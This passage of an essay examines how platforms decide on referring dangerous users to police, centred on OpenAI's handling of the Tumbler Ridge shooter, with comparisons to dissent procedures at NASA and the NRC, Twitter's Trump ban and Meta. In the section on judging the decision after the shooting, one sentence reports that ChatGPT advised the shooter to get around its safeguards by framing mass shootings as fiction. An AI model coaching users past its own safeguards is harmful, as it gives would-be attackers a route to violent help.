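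### What OpenAI changed

In her letter, dated 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that the looser criteria no longer require a stated target, means and timing, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today." She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive the automated systems are to possible violence.

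By April, OpenAI was saying that it investigates in depth the small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm, and that staff rate the overall risk using "structured criteria." The company didn't explain in that description what the criteria are or who decides if the investigators and the outside experts disagree.

After the changes, OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk, although reviewers can now infer that an attack may be close even if the user gives no date. This does not fit well with O'Leary's statement about the June 2025 account. To refer it, a reviewer would have had to call the danger imminent in June, eight months before the attack. Either OpenAI now uses the word loosely or the reviewer would have been wrong about the timing. OpenAI could make the rule clearer by dropping "imminent" and stating how likely and how serious the harm has to be.

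O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago." Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company wouldn't say exactly when the changes took effect, despite repeated questions. The date matters because, if the looser criteria were in force before February 10, OpenAI already had on file an account that met its criteria for referral to police. O'Leary wrote of what would happen "if it were discovered today," but the company had discovered the account the previous June.

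The letter doesn't mention anyone applying the new criteria to old cases. A company that lowers its threshold should apply the new one at least to the old cases its staff argued about. The people who lost those arguments will remember some of the cases. Karim, for instance, could name the novelist's file straight away.

The Next Web (2026) points out that these changes are voluntary and that OpenAI can reverse them whenever it likes.

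### What the number of referrals shows

OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of more than 800 a year. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't compare the figure with any earlier quarter, so the size of any increase is unknown.

Even a comparison with 2025 wouldn't show the effect of the looser criteria. More people may be using ChatGPT now, which would increase referrals even under the old criteria. OpenAI could also have made its software more sensitive, hired more investigators or changed how it counts referrals.

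The bigger omission is what happened after the referrals. Rijo points out that OpenAI also didn't say how many led to arrests or charges, which countries' police received them, or how many users they were drawn from. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots." That could be true if 150 of the 200 people referred were dangerous, or if only four were, as in the earlier example of 204 reports, and police visited nearly 200 harmless people.

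OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 legally required reports of suspected child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Referrals for violence are still very few by comparison. But governments made only 146 requests for the content of users' conversations in the same six months, and OpenAI made more referrals than that on its own initiative in the following three months.

The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymized examples and "relevant data," but it hasn't committed to publishing particular figures. The most useful figures for judging the threshold would be how many referrals the police thought worth pursuing and how many cases OpenAI's staff debated but didn't refer.

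### Brazil and Florida

OpenAI supported its claim about disrupting violent plots by linking to news reports about two cases. In the first, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo. They accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI had passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

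The farmer denies guilt through his lawyer. A court released him on August 13, after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. If it is false, he was detained and separated from his son because of a mistake. Either way, the case shows the risk involved in a lower threshold for referrals. The farmer and his family bear most of the risk of a mistaken referral, whereas OpenAI could bear the risk of a mistaken ban.

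His lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The novelist's messages alone would look like a series of remarks about a gun, a warehouse and the police, but with the replies an officer could see that most of the conversation was about dialogue and first chapters. Leaving out the replies protects no one's privacy, because the user is the only person in the conversation. The replies could equally make the farmer look worse, but either way the police would be judging the whole conversation.

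The Brazilian case is also weak support for the figure OpenAI published with it, which was 200 or more referrals between July and September. Counting back 54 days from August 13, his detention began about June 20, so OpenAI probably made the referral before July.

The other link led to a Florida television station's report on a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. Cyberstalking usually means repeatedly harassing a particular person online, so the harm may already be under way and the victim may be easy to identify. A referral can then protect someone even if no attack is planned, and a rule that requires an imminent attack could miss such cases. Any claim about what the referral prevented depends partly on whether Florida's police would have found the suspect without OpenAI's help.

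### Judging the decision after the shooting

Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge in April that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI hadn't alerted the police. O'Leary had already said that the company would refer the same account to police under its new criteria. In these statements, neither conceded that anyone had misapplied the old criteria. O'Leary defended the original finding as based on "what we could see at that time."

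That is a fair defence in principle. People who know an outcome tend to think it was easier to predict than it was, which is called hindsight bias. Anyone reading the messages today knows that the writer killed eight people, and will find it hard to imagine taking them for fantasy or fiction.

OpenAI fought to keep the conversations secret, but on December 3 a federal judge ordered their release, except for advice about weapons and explosives. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) describes what the families' lawyers had quoted from them. In spring 2025, before the ban, Van Rootselaar wrote that she enjoyed thinking about carrying out a mass attack, and that she sometimes considered acting on it but just hadn't. At some point she also asked about attacking a particular shopping mall and wrote that she was going to do it.

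If the reviewers had read the exchange about the mall in June 2025, their conclusion would be hard to defend even under the old criteria, because she had named a target and stated an intention. A careful person who had read only the earlier exchange could have reached either conclusion. The families' lawyers chose these passages from a much longer record after the attack, when they knew what to look for. The reviewers had to judge what the software flagged and whatever they could find around it.

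According to CP24, Mother Jones has also reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. Karim suspects the novelist of using fiction in the same way, and the report makes a fictional frame weaker evidence of innocence than Ruth assumed. But thousands of people who use that frame really are writing fiction.

#### What one attack can prove

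Suppose OpenAI's staff closed 100 cases after concluding that each had a 1 percent chance of ending in an attack, and suppose they were right every time. The chance that at least one of the 100 would end in an attack is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

So the company could well see an attack even if its staff had judged every case accurately. Afterwards, people outside the company would study that one file without seeing the other 99. The attack alone therefore can't show that the reviewers misread the messages.

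The reviewers may still have been wrong to close the case. Reporting all 100 such cases would, on average, have sent the police after 99 harmless people and one future attacker. If the attack was likely to be a school shooting, many people would accept that. On the evidence so far, the more convincing criticism of OpenAI is that its threshold for reporting was too high, even if its reviewers judged the risk accurately.

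A fairer test would hide the outcome from the people judging the file. OpenAI could take the June 2025 file as its reviewers saw it, change the identifying details, and mix it with 50 others that staff had debated and not referred. Outside threat assessors would say which ones they would report. If most of them picked out this file, the reviewers had missed something others could see. If they couldn't tell it from the rest, reporting Van Rootselaar would have meant reporting many of the other users too. Some assessors would recognise the case because it is now so famous, so the company would do better to run such tests routinely, before it knows how any of the cases end.

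The same caution applies to the employees who urged a referral. They were right about this account, and their warning deserved a serious answer whatever happened later. But the attack doesn't show how good their judgment was in general. Their record would be remarkable if this was one of three users they urged OpenAI to report that year, but the leaders would have had more reason to doubt them if it was one of 300. To assess their judgment, OpenAI would need to know which other users they had wanted to report and what became of those people.

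## Whether the losing side's view is written down

A company can assess its dissenters' judgment only if it recorded their views before anyone knew the outcome. Moderation software normally records the action, the rule cited, the reviewer and the time, which the company needs to carry out the decision and audit it later. It records reasons less often, particularly those of reviewers on the losing side.

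### What moderation systems keep

The Reddit logs described earlier preserve disagreements, because both actions stay in the log when one moderator reverses another. But only about 16 percent of the comments had a readable reason, so for the rest a researcher has to guess what the argument was about.

Facebook's contractors in Phoenix had to give the right reason for a removal. But a category like "credible threat" identifies the rule without giving the argument for applying it. If Ruth closed the novelist's file under such a system, the entry might read "no violation" and omit the drafts that persuaded her.

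Companies that combine several reviewers' votes may keep a fuller record of disagreement. Facebook's CLARA system, for example, must have stored each reviewer's decision. But software of that kind treats Karim's minority vote as a sign that he is less reliable, and it cannot assess whether his objection had merit.

### What Europe requires companies to tell the user

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires companies that host users' content to send a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content or account for breaking the law or the company's rules. The statement must cover:

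- what the restriction is, and where and for how long it applies;
- the facts the company relied on, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the content;
- whether software detected the content or took part in the decision;
- which law or rule the company applied, and why the content broke it;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

Online platforms, except the smallest, also send their statements to a public database. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database's fields correspond to what the law requires in a statement. The law doesn't require a statement to say how many reviewers took part or whether they agreed, so a ban that passed by two votes to one produces the same statement as a unanimous one.

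The company also has to give a statement only when it restricts something. If it leaves the novelist's account alone, it doesn't have to give one, even though Karim objected. Referring the novelist to the police doesn't trigger the duty either, because a referral isn't one of the listed restrictions. Someone who reports content has a right to hear what the company decided, but software flagged the novelist, so no one has that right here.

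The disagreement belongs in an internal file that an appeal reviewer or auditor can open, not in the user's notice. If the notice included the dissent, a wrongly banned novelist could quote Ruth in his appeal, but a man planning an attack would learn exactly what had worried Karim.

### Procedures for written dissent

Some organisations outside the technology industry already have a formal way to put a disagreement on record, and so does the Oversight Board.

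| Procedure | Who may use it | Who must answer | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA formal dissent | NASA's own employees | The next manager up, then each higher level on appeal | No fixed deadline |
| Nuclear regulator, non-concurrence | Employees who helped write or review a draft | Usually a senior manager | Target of 11 to 15 business days |
| Nuclear regulator, differing professional opinion | Any employee or contractor | An office director or regional administrator | Target of 11 to 21 business days |
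| Oversight Board minority view | Board members who disagree with a ruling | Nobody | The Board publishes it with the ruling |

NASA set up its dissent procedure after the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the flight, engineers had asked for pictures of possible wing damage, but managers didn't obtain them. Under the current rules in NASA (2023), people who disagree with a decision can either support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, then their separate positions, reasons and recommendations, and present these jointly to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal up to the head of the agency, and an official who rejects the dissent while an appeal is still possible has to explain why.

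The joint statement of facts would be particularly useful in content moderation, because without it a lawyer's first impression of the novelist could depend on who wrote the escalation note.

NASA also tries to reserve its dissent procedure for serious objections. Early training slides, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, rule out remarks such as "The other alternative is better." According to Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, senior specialists outside the project's chain of command and budget guide dissenters through the process. The three engineers also describe "churn", a problem in which colleagues keep fighting a decision but nobody files a dissent that would force an answer.

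How often NASA's staff use the process is unknown. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach (2020), in *Stifling Dissent*, a report for the watchdog group POGO, found no central record of dissents. A NASA safety manager told them that at least two dissents had reached the head of the agency. He had earlier said that two cases he helped with took four to seven months. NASA usually delays the disputed decision in the meantime, although a manager can go ahead by accepting responsibility for the risk.

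#### The nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created its differing professional opinions process in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. According to NRC (2023), staff and contractors can use it to challenge an established position on almost any technical, legal or policy question. A panel that knows the subject examines the objection and reports to an official, who must give the dissenter a decision with reasons. The agency keeps the file. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach write that the panel has at least three members, one of whom should come from a list the dissenter suggests. The dissenter can stay anonymous by working through a stand-in, and can ask the agency to publish the file with or without their name.

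A second route, non-concurrence, dates from 2006 and covers documents still in draft. It suits a trust and safety team better because a manager can still change the decision.

From 2010 to 2018, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) filed about 15 non-concurrences and three differing professional opinions a year. Some changed the agency's practice. In 2019, an employee's objection about nuclear fuel led the NRC to clarify its policies, but only after he appealed an initial rejection.

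Managers mainly complain that the process is slow. Most differing professional opinions between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) argued that the NRC should hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources". In March 2026, the agency cut its target for these opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff now rank each objection by its importance to safety, check whether the agency has already dealt with it, and work on nothing else until they finish. Two trials of the faster non-concurrence process averaged 7.5 business days. Two trials are too few to show whether the answers are as good as before, and even a week would be far too long for deciding whether the novelist is dangerous.

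#### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board tries to reach consensus and decides by majority when it can't. Its published rulings often explain what "a minority" thought, without naming the members. In April 2021, for instance, the Board upheld Facebook's removal of a Dutch video in which adults wore blackface as the folklore character Zwarte Piet. The majority thought that allowing such images would contribute to discrimination against Black people. A minority saw too little evidence linking this video to that harm.

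Meta has to carry out the ruling and respond publicly to the Board's recommendations, but it doesn't have to answer the minority. Anyone who brings a similar case can still use the minority's written argument. Readers can also see that the members agreed about what the video showed but disagreed about how much evidence of harm to require, which they couldn't have learned from the vote count alone.

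### What happened to people who dissented

The NRC has collected more evidence than most employers on how filing a dissent affects a career, and much of it is unflattering. Government Executive (2014) reported that 25 percent of objectors said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them afterwards, and only 32 percent felt that anyone had fully considered their views before the decision. According to Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 75 percent of those who answered a 2013 survey about non-concurrence said they had received a worse performance rating because of their non-concurrence.

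They also report that every respondent to a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions described negative consequences, but the survey may have had only one respondent. Lochbaum (2018) raised this possibility in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* after obtaining an uncensored page of the results, on which every answer was either 0 or 100 percent. Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, still thought the agency had a serious problem, partly because more than one dissenter had told him privately that they had suffered for dissenting.

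The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes an internal study that draws on larger surveys. In 2015, 77 percent of employees thought it was safe to speak up, up from 45 percent in 1998. But about a third believed that using the formal procedures damaged a career, and about half didn't know whether it did. The agency's inspector general had earlier confirmed that several people's ratings fell just after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not show that filing caused the drop. Someone already on bad terms with a manager may be more likely both to file an objection and to get a poor rating.

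The study's conclusion that perceived reprisal matters as much as actual reprisal seems right, since a reviewer who expects punishment will keep quiet whether or not it would come. Contract moderators have more to fear than federal employees, because they can lose their jobs over a few disagreements with an auditor. A company that wants written dissent from moderators should at least leave the cases they dispute out of their accuracy scores.

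### What OpenAI's policy covers

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 12, 2026) applies to employees, contractors and other workers. It prohibits retaliation and covers concerns about misconduct, such as breaking the law or company rules. It also covers any "AI safety concern", meaning a good-faith concern that OpenAI's products, models or services could harm customers, other people or society.

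The policy doesn't mention disagreements over what to do about one user. Its examples of safety concerns are about systems, such as poor safeguards against known misuse or a model that produces unsafe output. The definition is broad enough for Karim to argue that a man using a chatbot to plan an attack is a risk of harm from misuse of the product. Ruth would find it harder to make her concern fit, because she worries that the company itself will send police to an innocent man's home, and she would probably have to present that as mishandling of user data.

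If Karim did report the case, the compliance team would consult experts to find out whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. That could help him if an executive had never seen the conversation about the dismissal. If everyone had read the whole file and disagreed with him, the team could conclude that the decision had involved the appropriate people and take no further action. The policy also states that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong" if a decision was well meant, well reasoned and properly debated.

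That is fair, and no company could investigate every lost argument. But the policy doesn't require anyone to keep Karim's view with the decision or answer it in writing. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days. It sets no deadline for responding to a safety concern, even if the concern is about an attack next week.

Staff can raise either kind of concern anonymously, through a line that OpenAI (2026) says it opened in April 2024. They can also go to outside authorities, including law enforcement. The same policy lists misuse of user data as misconduct, so it isn't clear whether a reviewer would be protected if they gave the police a user's conversations after the company had decided not to.

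So the policy is mainly for reporting wrongdoing and broad risks. A reviewer who loses an argument about one account might be able to use it, but would have to present an ordinary disagreement as a complaint about the company.

### Why companies avoid written dissent

The most serious objection to writing down the losing side's view is legal. If the novelist kills someone, the victims' lawyers can demand the company's internal documents, and a note from Karim predicting the attack would be the first thing they showed a jury. A company lawyer therefore has good reason to prefer that Karim make his case by telephone rather than in writing.

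The disagreement will probably leave traces even without a formal record, because people argue in chat messages and emails and can testify about what they remember. A proper record would at least put the reasons for the decision next to the objection, whereas a stray message such as "this guy is going to do it" comes with no context. This doesn't fully answer the lawyer, because in some lawsuits a clear written warning would cost the company money. Managers who accept that cost do so because they want to learn from their mistakes.

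Leaks are a smaller problem. The record can refer to the user's messages instead of copying them, and the company can restrict access to it and delete it after a fixed period unless a legal case requires keeping it. These precautions also protect the user from having a permanent file that calls him a possible killer.

Van Schooten and Schwellenbach distinguish channels that only report a dissent to leaders from channels that investigate and resolve it. The NRC's delays come from resolving dissents, whereas writing one down takes minutes. If a company had 1,000 split judgments a quarter and each record took ten minutes, the records would take about 167 hours a quarter, or roughly a third of one full-time job. The action can go ahead while the objection is being recorded.

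A written record can also make people more guarded. Ruth may hesitate to write that the man is harmless if she might have to read it aloud in court. Keeping the form short and factual helps, but people will still be somewhat less candid.

#### What comes out later

A dispute that nobody recorded can still become public, usually through people who have a reason to talk. Those who lost the argument and later seem to have been right may go to a journalist, while those who won are more likely to stay silent on their lawyers' advice. In the OpenAI case, outsiders learned that some staff had wanted to call the police, but very little about how their colleagues replied. Accounts differ even on how many people recommended a referral. A one-page record written in June 2025 would have settled the number, and it might have helped the company as easily as the plaintiffs.

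Written dissent can be distorted if one side controls the file. In 1974 Thomas Boyatt, an American diplomat, wrote a memo criticising his government's handling of the crisis in Cyprus. When a House committee demanded it, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded the committee to accept an "amalgamation" of several memos instead. According to Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, Boyatt said officials had cut his text into pieces and mixed it with other material to disguise it. The State Department released the original more than 30 years later, after losing a lawsuit. A company could prevent this by letting the dissenter write the statement and barring anyone else from editing it.

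### Whether dissent improves decisions

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has studied whether a group can get the benefits of disagreement by assigning someone to disagree. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew that it matched the assigned role, or knew that it didn't. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the devil's advocates. In a related experiment, people who had faced a devil's advocate tended to come up with new arguments for what they already believed.

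One plausible explanation is that people take an objection more seriously when someone is willing to be unpopular for raising it. If so, asking Mei to argue Karim's side would be a poor substitute for inviting Karim. An assigned critic may still be better than none, since Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's advice.

Nemeth's experiments measured people's thinking, but an original idea can be wrong. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) came closer to testing accuracy. They gave three-person groups a hiring task with one best candidate and divided the information among the members. Groups that disagreed at the start found the best candidate more often than groups that agreed on a wrong candidate, even when no member had initially favoured the best one.

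All this research is about dissent that people hear before they decide. No published study seems to have tested whether keeping a written dissent afterwards makes decisions better. The nearest evidence is a 1999 review of research on accountability, in which Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more self-critically when they expect to explain their reasoning to someone whose opinion they don't know. Someone who has to answer Karim in writing knows his opinion but not a later auditor's, so the effect might carry over.

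There is better evidence that records help an organisation learn. In the Norwegian breast screening study, the programme had kept each reader's original score. Without those scores, the cases that a meeting had dismissed would have looked like all the others, and nobody could have followed them up. A company could record and follow up its own split judgments in the same way. It could also test directly whether written dissents affect decisions, by requiring them in a random half of split cases and having reviewers who don't know which half a case came from judge the results.

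### A model record

The record below covers the novelist's case and assumes that the company refers a user to the police when it puts the chance of a planned attack above 10 percent. Ruth, Karim and Mei gave their estimates before they talked. They agreed on the facts, and Karim wrote the dissent himself. The next reviewer should read the conversations before the record.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
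| Question | Is the chance that this user is planning an attack above 10 percent? |
| Agreed facts | He has spent three weeks on a novel whose narrator plans to return to a warehouse with a gun. The drafts show real revision. He named a real industrial estate and asked how long police would take to reach it on a weekday morning. A month earlier he asked how to contest a dismissal. |
| Not known | Whether he owns a gun, and where he used to work |
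| Material read | Both conversations in full, by all three reviewers |
| First estimates | Ruth 3 percent, Mei 2 percent, Karim 20 percent |
| Decision | Send a warning about the police question. No ban and no referral. |
| Reasons | Most of his messages are about the writing, and he has stated no intention outside the story. |
| Dissent, by Karim | The story matches his own life too closely. A novelist can invent a response time, but an attacker needs the real one. Tell the police now. |
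| Reply to the dissent | Writers often check details they could invent. The dismissal raises the risk, but his only question about it was how to contest it. |
| What would change the decision | He asks how to get a gun, names a person or a date, or turns out to have worked on that estate. |
| Decided by | Escalations lead on duty, March 4, 3:20 p.m. |
| Next review | March 18, by someone new to the case, or the same day if he returns to the subject |
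| What happened later | |

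## Who makes the final decision and who answers for it

The model record of the novelist's case names the escalations lead on duty as the person who decided. Many companies would struggle to fill in that line, because several people each approved part of the decision, or because an executive changed it on a call and nobody took notes.

| Arrangement | Who can overrule the decision | Who takes the blame |
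|---|---|---|
| One named decision-maker | That person's managers, up to the chief executive | Mainly the person named |
| A committee with sign-offs | Any member can block action, and a senior executive can usually overrule them all | Each member for one part, and often nobody for the whole |
| An outside body | Often nobody, if its rulings bind the company | The company for the original decision, the outside body for its ruling |

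Naming one decision-maker is the fastest of the three arrangements, and everybody knows whom to ask for an explanation. It fails if that person doesn't have the authority to act. For example, if the escalations lead can't call the police without a lawyer's approval, the lead will take the blame for a choice the lawyer made. One person can also be tired or stubborn, so somebody more senior should be able to reverse the decision and put their own name to the reversal.

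Committees bring in knowledge that no single person has. A lawyer knows what the company may disclose, and a specialist in violence knows which details are worrying. But a company can get that knowledge from advisers without giving each of them a veto. The lawyer would then write down the legal risk, and the lead would decide whether to accept it.

### The problem of many hands

When many people share a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible if something goes wrong. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about government, where many officials contribute to what is done.

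Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed to the outcome and whether they had a good excuse, such as ignorance they couldn't have helped. Thompson rejected two simpler approaches. Blaming whoever is in charge excuses the subordinates who knew better, and may punish a leader for something nobody reported. Blaming the whole organisation treats the clerk who objected the same as the manager who ignored the objection.

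Suppose the company closes the novelist's case and he then attacks the industrial estate. Ruth gave an opinion and expected someone senior to check it. The lawyer answered a question about privacy law. The head of policy assumed the lawyer had read the conversations. The executive approved what looked like a unanimous recommendation. All four could truthfully describe their part this way, and none of them thinks they decided to close the case.

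By Thompson's test, Ruth has a fairly good excuse, since she read everything and gave her honest view. The head of policy has a worse one, because he or she could have corrected the assumption by asking a single question. The executive could have asked whether anybody disagreed. Several people can each be fully responsible for the same mistake, so blaming the executive doesn't clear the head of policy. The company could make responsibility easier to judge by having each signer record what they read and what they were approving.

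### Twitter's suspension of Donald Trump

Twitter's permanent suspension of Donald Trump on January 8, 2021, shows how hard it can be to find out who made a decision, even after many of the internal messages become public.

On January 6, 2021, Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. Twitter locked his account for 12 hours and warned him that further violations could lead to a permanent ban. The Washington Times (2022) reports that he had one "strike" left. On the morning of January 8, he tweeted that the 75 million "great American Patriots" who had voted for him would have a "GIANT VOICE" and that nobody would treat them unfairly. He then tweeted that he wouldn't attend Joe Biden's inauguration.

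Policy staff assessed the tweets and found no violation. One of them, Anika Collier Navaroli, wrote that she saw no clear or coded incitement in the first tweet and would tell colleagues that her team had cleared it. ABC17 News quotes another employee, who called the tweet about the inauguration "a clear no vio." A different employee asked whether that tweet could be proof that Trump didn't support a peaceful transition.

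Less than 90 minutes after staff had cleared the tweets, Vijaya Gadde, the head of legal, policy and trust, asked whether the first one might be coded incitement to further violence, according to a thread by the journalist Bari Weiss reproduced on a Telegram channel called The Twitter Files. Members of an enforcement team then suggested that the tweet could break the rule against glorifying violence if "American Patriots" meant the rioters.

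Many employees wanted Trump banned. More than 300 had signed a letter to the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, and The Washington Times quotes a message about staff who compared the colleagues applying the policy to "Nazis following orders." Twitter announced the ban that evening. It said it had read the two tweets in light of the riot and plans for more armed protests on January 17.

#### What the messages and the witnesses leave out

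The messages came out in December 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter and gave several journalists access to its records. In *Why Twitter Really Banned Trump*, Weiss, Grafstein and colleagues (2022) treat the two tweets as only the ostensible reason for the ban. The messages are good evidence of what staff thought that morning, because staff wrote them before anyone knew the outcome. But Weiss chose which ones to publish, and much of the argument took place on video calls.

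Navaroli describes those calls in the Columbia Journalism Review. Later that day, she drafted the recommendation that Twitter should "immediately" and permanently suspend Trump for glorifying violence. She spent the next five hours explaining it to Twitter's leaders in what she calls chaotic meetings. Afterwards, she had no idea which way they would decide. When Twitter published its announcement, she recognised the words as essentially hers.

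The employee best known for clearing Trump's tweet also wrote the case for banning him. Someone who read only the released messages would think that executives had overruled her. She may have changed her mind as she saw how people were interpreting the tweet, or after her bosses asked her to look at it again. Both are ordinary reasons to revise a judgment, though the second raises more concern about pressure. Her account is also incomplete, because she wasn't there when the leaders decided.

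Her testimony is mostly about the months before the ban. In July 2022 she appeared anonymously before the House committee investigating the riot, and Botros (2022) quotes her as saying that one of Trump's December tweets was "essentially sticking a flag in D.C. on January 6th." She thought Twitter had acted too late. At another House hearing, in February 2023, she testified that her team had found in 2019 that Trump broke the rules when he told four congresswomen to "go back" to other countries. She said that Del Harvey, then vice president of trust and safety, overruled the team and that Twitter soon removed the phrase from its examples of abuse. If her account is right, executives had overruled staff in Trump's favour before they banned him.

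The Washington Post obtained other records that Twitter had given the first committee, including a five-page memo, written afterward, about the suspension discussions. None of them showed federal officials pushing Twitter to act against Trump's account. The memo is probably the closest thing to a proper record of the decision, but the committee never published it.

Twitter's executives were entitled to reconsider their staff's decision. They also seem to have changed the question from whether Trump's words called for violence to how people who had just stormed the Capitol would understand them. That was a reasonable question two days after a riot, but a company that asks it about one leader should ask it about others. Weiss fairly noted that Twitter had left up a tweet in which Ethiopia's prime minister urged citizens to take up arms, and hadn't banned him.

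#### Who answered for it

A few days after Twitter banned Donald Trump, Jack Dorsey publicly defended the decision but said it set a dangerous precedent. Elon Musk reversed the ban in November 2022 after holding a poll on his own account. He overruled the company's process by himself in a weekend, but the public knew who was responsible.

Facebook had also suspended Trump indefinitely after the riot, and it referred the case to the Oversight Board. In May 2021 the Board agreed that the suspension was justified but objected that Facebook's rules contained no indefinite penalty. It wrote that by imposing one and then asking the Board to resolve the matter, "Facebook seeks to avoid its responsibilities." It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook chose a suspension of at least two years and let Trump back in early 2023. The Board was right to send the decision back,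 because an outside body can easily become one more party among whom responsibility is divided.

Trump sued both Meta and Twitter. Meta settled for $25 million in 2025. A federal judge dismissed the case against Twitter in 2022, but the company, by then called X, still settled for about $10 million in 2025. Dorsey and Gadde had left long before, so X paid the settlement under a new owner who had opposed the ban.

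### Public policy staff at Meta

The lawsuits against OpenAI raise the question of whether the people who manage its relations with governments also decide what happens to dangerous users. OpenAI denies that they do. Much more evidence on this question comes from Meta, where the team that writes the content rules has reported to the same executives as the team that lobbies governments. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, has publicly criticised the company for giving one organisation both jobs.

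The best-documented case comes from India. In August 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook staff had concluded that T. Raja Singh, a politician from the ruling party, should be banned for his posts about Muslims. Ankhi Das, the company's top public policy executive in India, opposed applying the hate speech rules to him and at least three other Hindu nationalists. She told staff that punishing the party's politicians would damage Facebook's business in the country. A company spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed that Das had raised concerns about the political consequences but said this wasn't the only factor. Facebook banned Singh a few weeks after the article appeared.

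In December 2020, a data scientist wrote in an internal memo, which Frances Haugen later released, that Facebook "routinely makes exceptions for powerful actors" and that consulting public policy staff regularly protected influential people. The data scientist proposed a barrier between public policy staff and the team consulting them, like the one newspapers try to keep between reporters and advertising staff. Meta's answer to such criticism, which it gave the Oversight Board about cross-check, is that public policy is only one of the teams it consults.

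Sarah Wynn-Williams worked on global public policy at Facebook until 2017. In her book *Careless People* (2025) and a complaint to American regulators, she describes how Facebook tried to enter China by designing censorship tools to suit the government, including a "chief editor" with the power to remove content. She also alleges that in 2017, under pressure from the Chinese government, the company shut down the page of Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident living in the United States.

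Meta calls the book a mix of old, previously reported claims and false accusations about its executives, and says it fired Wynn-Williams for poor performance and toxic behaviour. It says its past interest in China was no secret and that it never launched the service. It also says it acted against Guo for publishing other people's personal information. An arbitrator ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book, but this enforced a non-disparagement agreement and didn't settle whether the book was true.

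Wynn-Williams dealt with governments for Facebook, so she could see what officials asked for and how eager executives were to please them. She was less able to see what reviewers would have done with the same posts if nobody had asked. The censorship tools are evidence of what Facebook was prepared to build, but not of how it treated any actual post. In Guo's case, Beijing could have pressured Facebook and Guo could also have broken its rules.

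Meta's own statement about Das is therefore more useful than the memoir. Together with the memo, it is strong evidence that public policy staff influenced some decisions about powerful people. The evidence doesn't show how often their advice changed the result. Meta could measure that by having the content team record its decision before and after consulting the policy staff.

### Appeals and outside review

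Most people who think a company has made a mistake can complain only to the company. According to TSPA's *User Appeals*, the teams that made the original decisions often handle the appeals too, with the same tools. This can prevent two teams with different views from repeatedly restoring and banning the same accounts. But if the first reviewer made a mistake because the screen didn't show enough context, an appeal reviewer looking at the same screen is likely to repeat it.

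Some platforms also let people who reported a post appeal a decision to leave it up. These appeals are rarer and more valuable, since they can reveal harm the platform missed. European law requires online platforms above a certain size to accept them, and to keep qualified staff in charge of appeals instead of leaving the decision entirely to software.

Some cases can then go to an outside body. The Oversight Board hears appeals about Meta's platforms. The Digital Services Act also lets users in the European Union take disputes to independent bodies certified by national regulators. The largest of these is probably Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, which started with money from the Oversight Board's trust.

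| Route | Period | Cases | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms' own appeals in the EU, as counted by the European Commission | From 2024 | 165 million | About 30% |
| Anthropic's own appeals against bans | Second half of 2025 | 52,000 | About 3% |
| EU dispute bodies, on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe | Late 2024 to August 2025 | Over 1,500 decisions | Over 75% |
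| Oversight Board | 2023 | 53 decisions | About 90% |

None of these figures is an error rate for the platform as a whole. The Oversight Board looks for cases that raise a difficult issue. It received almost 400,000 appeals in 2023 and decided about one case for every 7,500. In many of the cases, Meta admitted its mistake as soon as the Board asked. Appeals Centre Europe finds for the user by default if the platform doesn't send it the disputed content, so some of its reversals show only that the platform didn't reply. Anthropic's low figure could mean that its bans are accurate, that spammers appeal automatically, or that its reviewers rarely change their minds.

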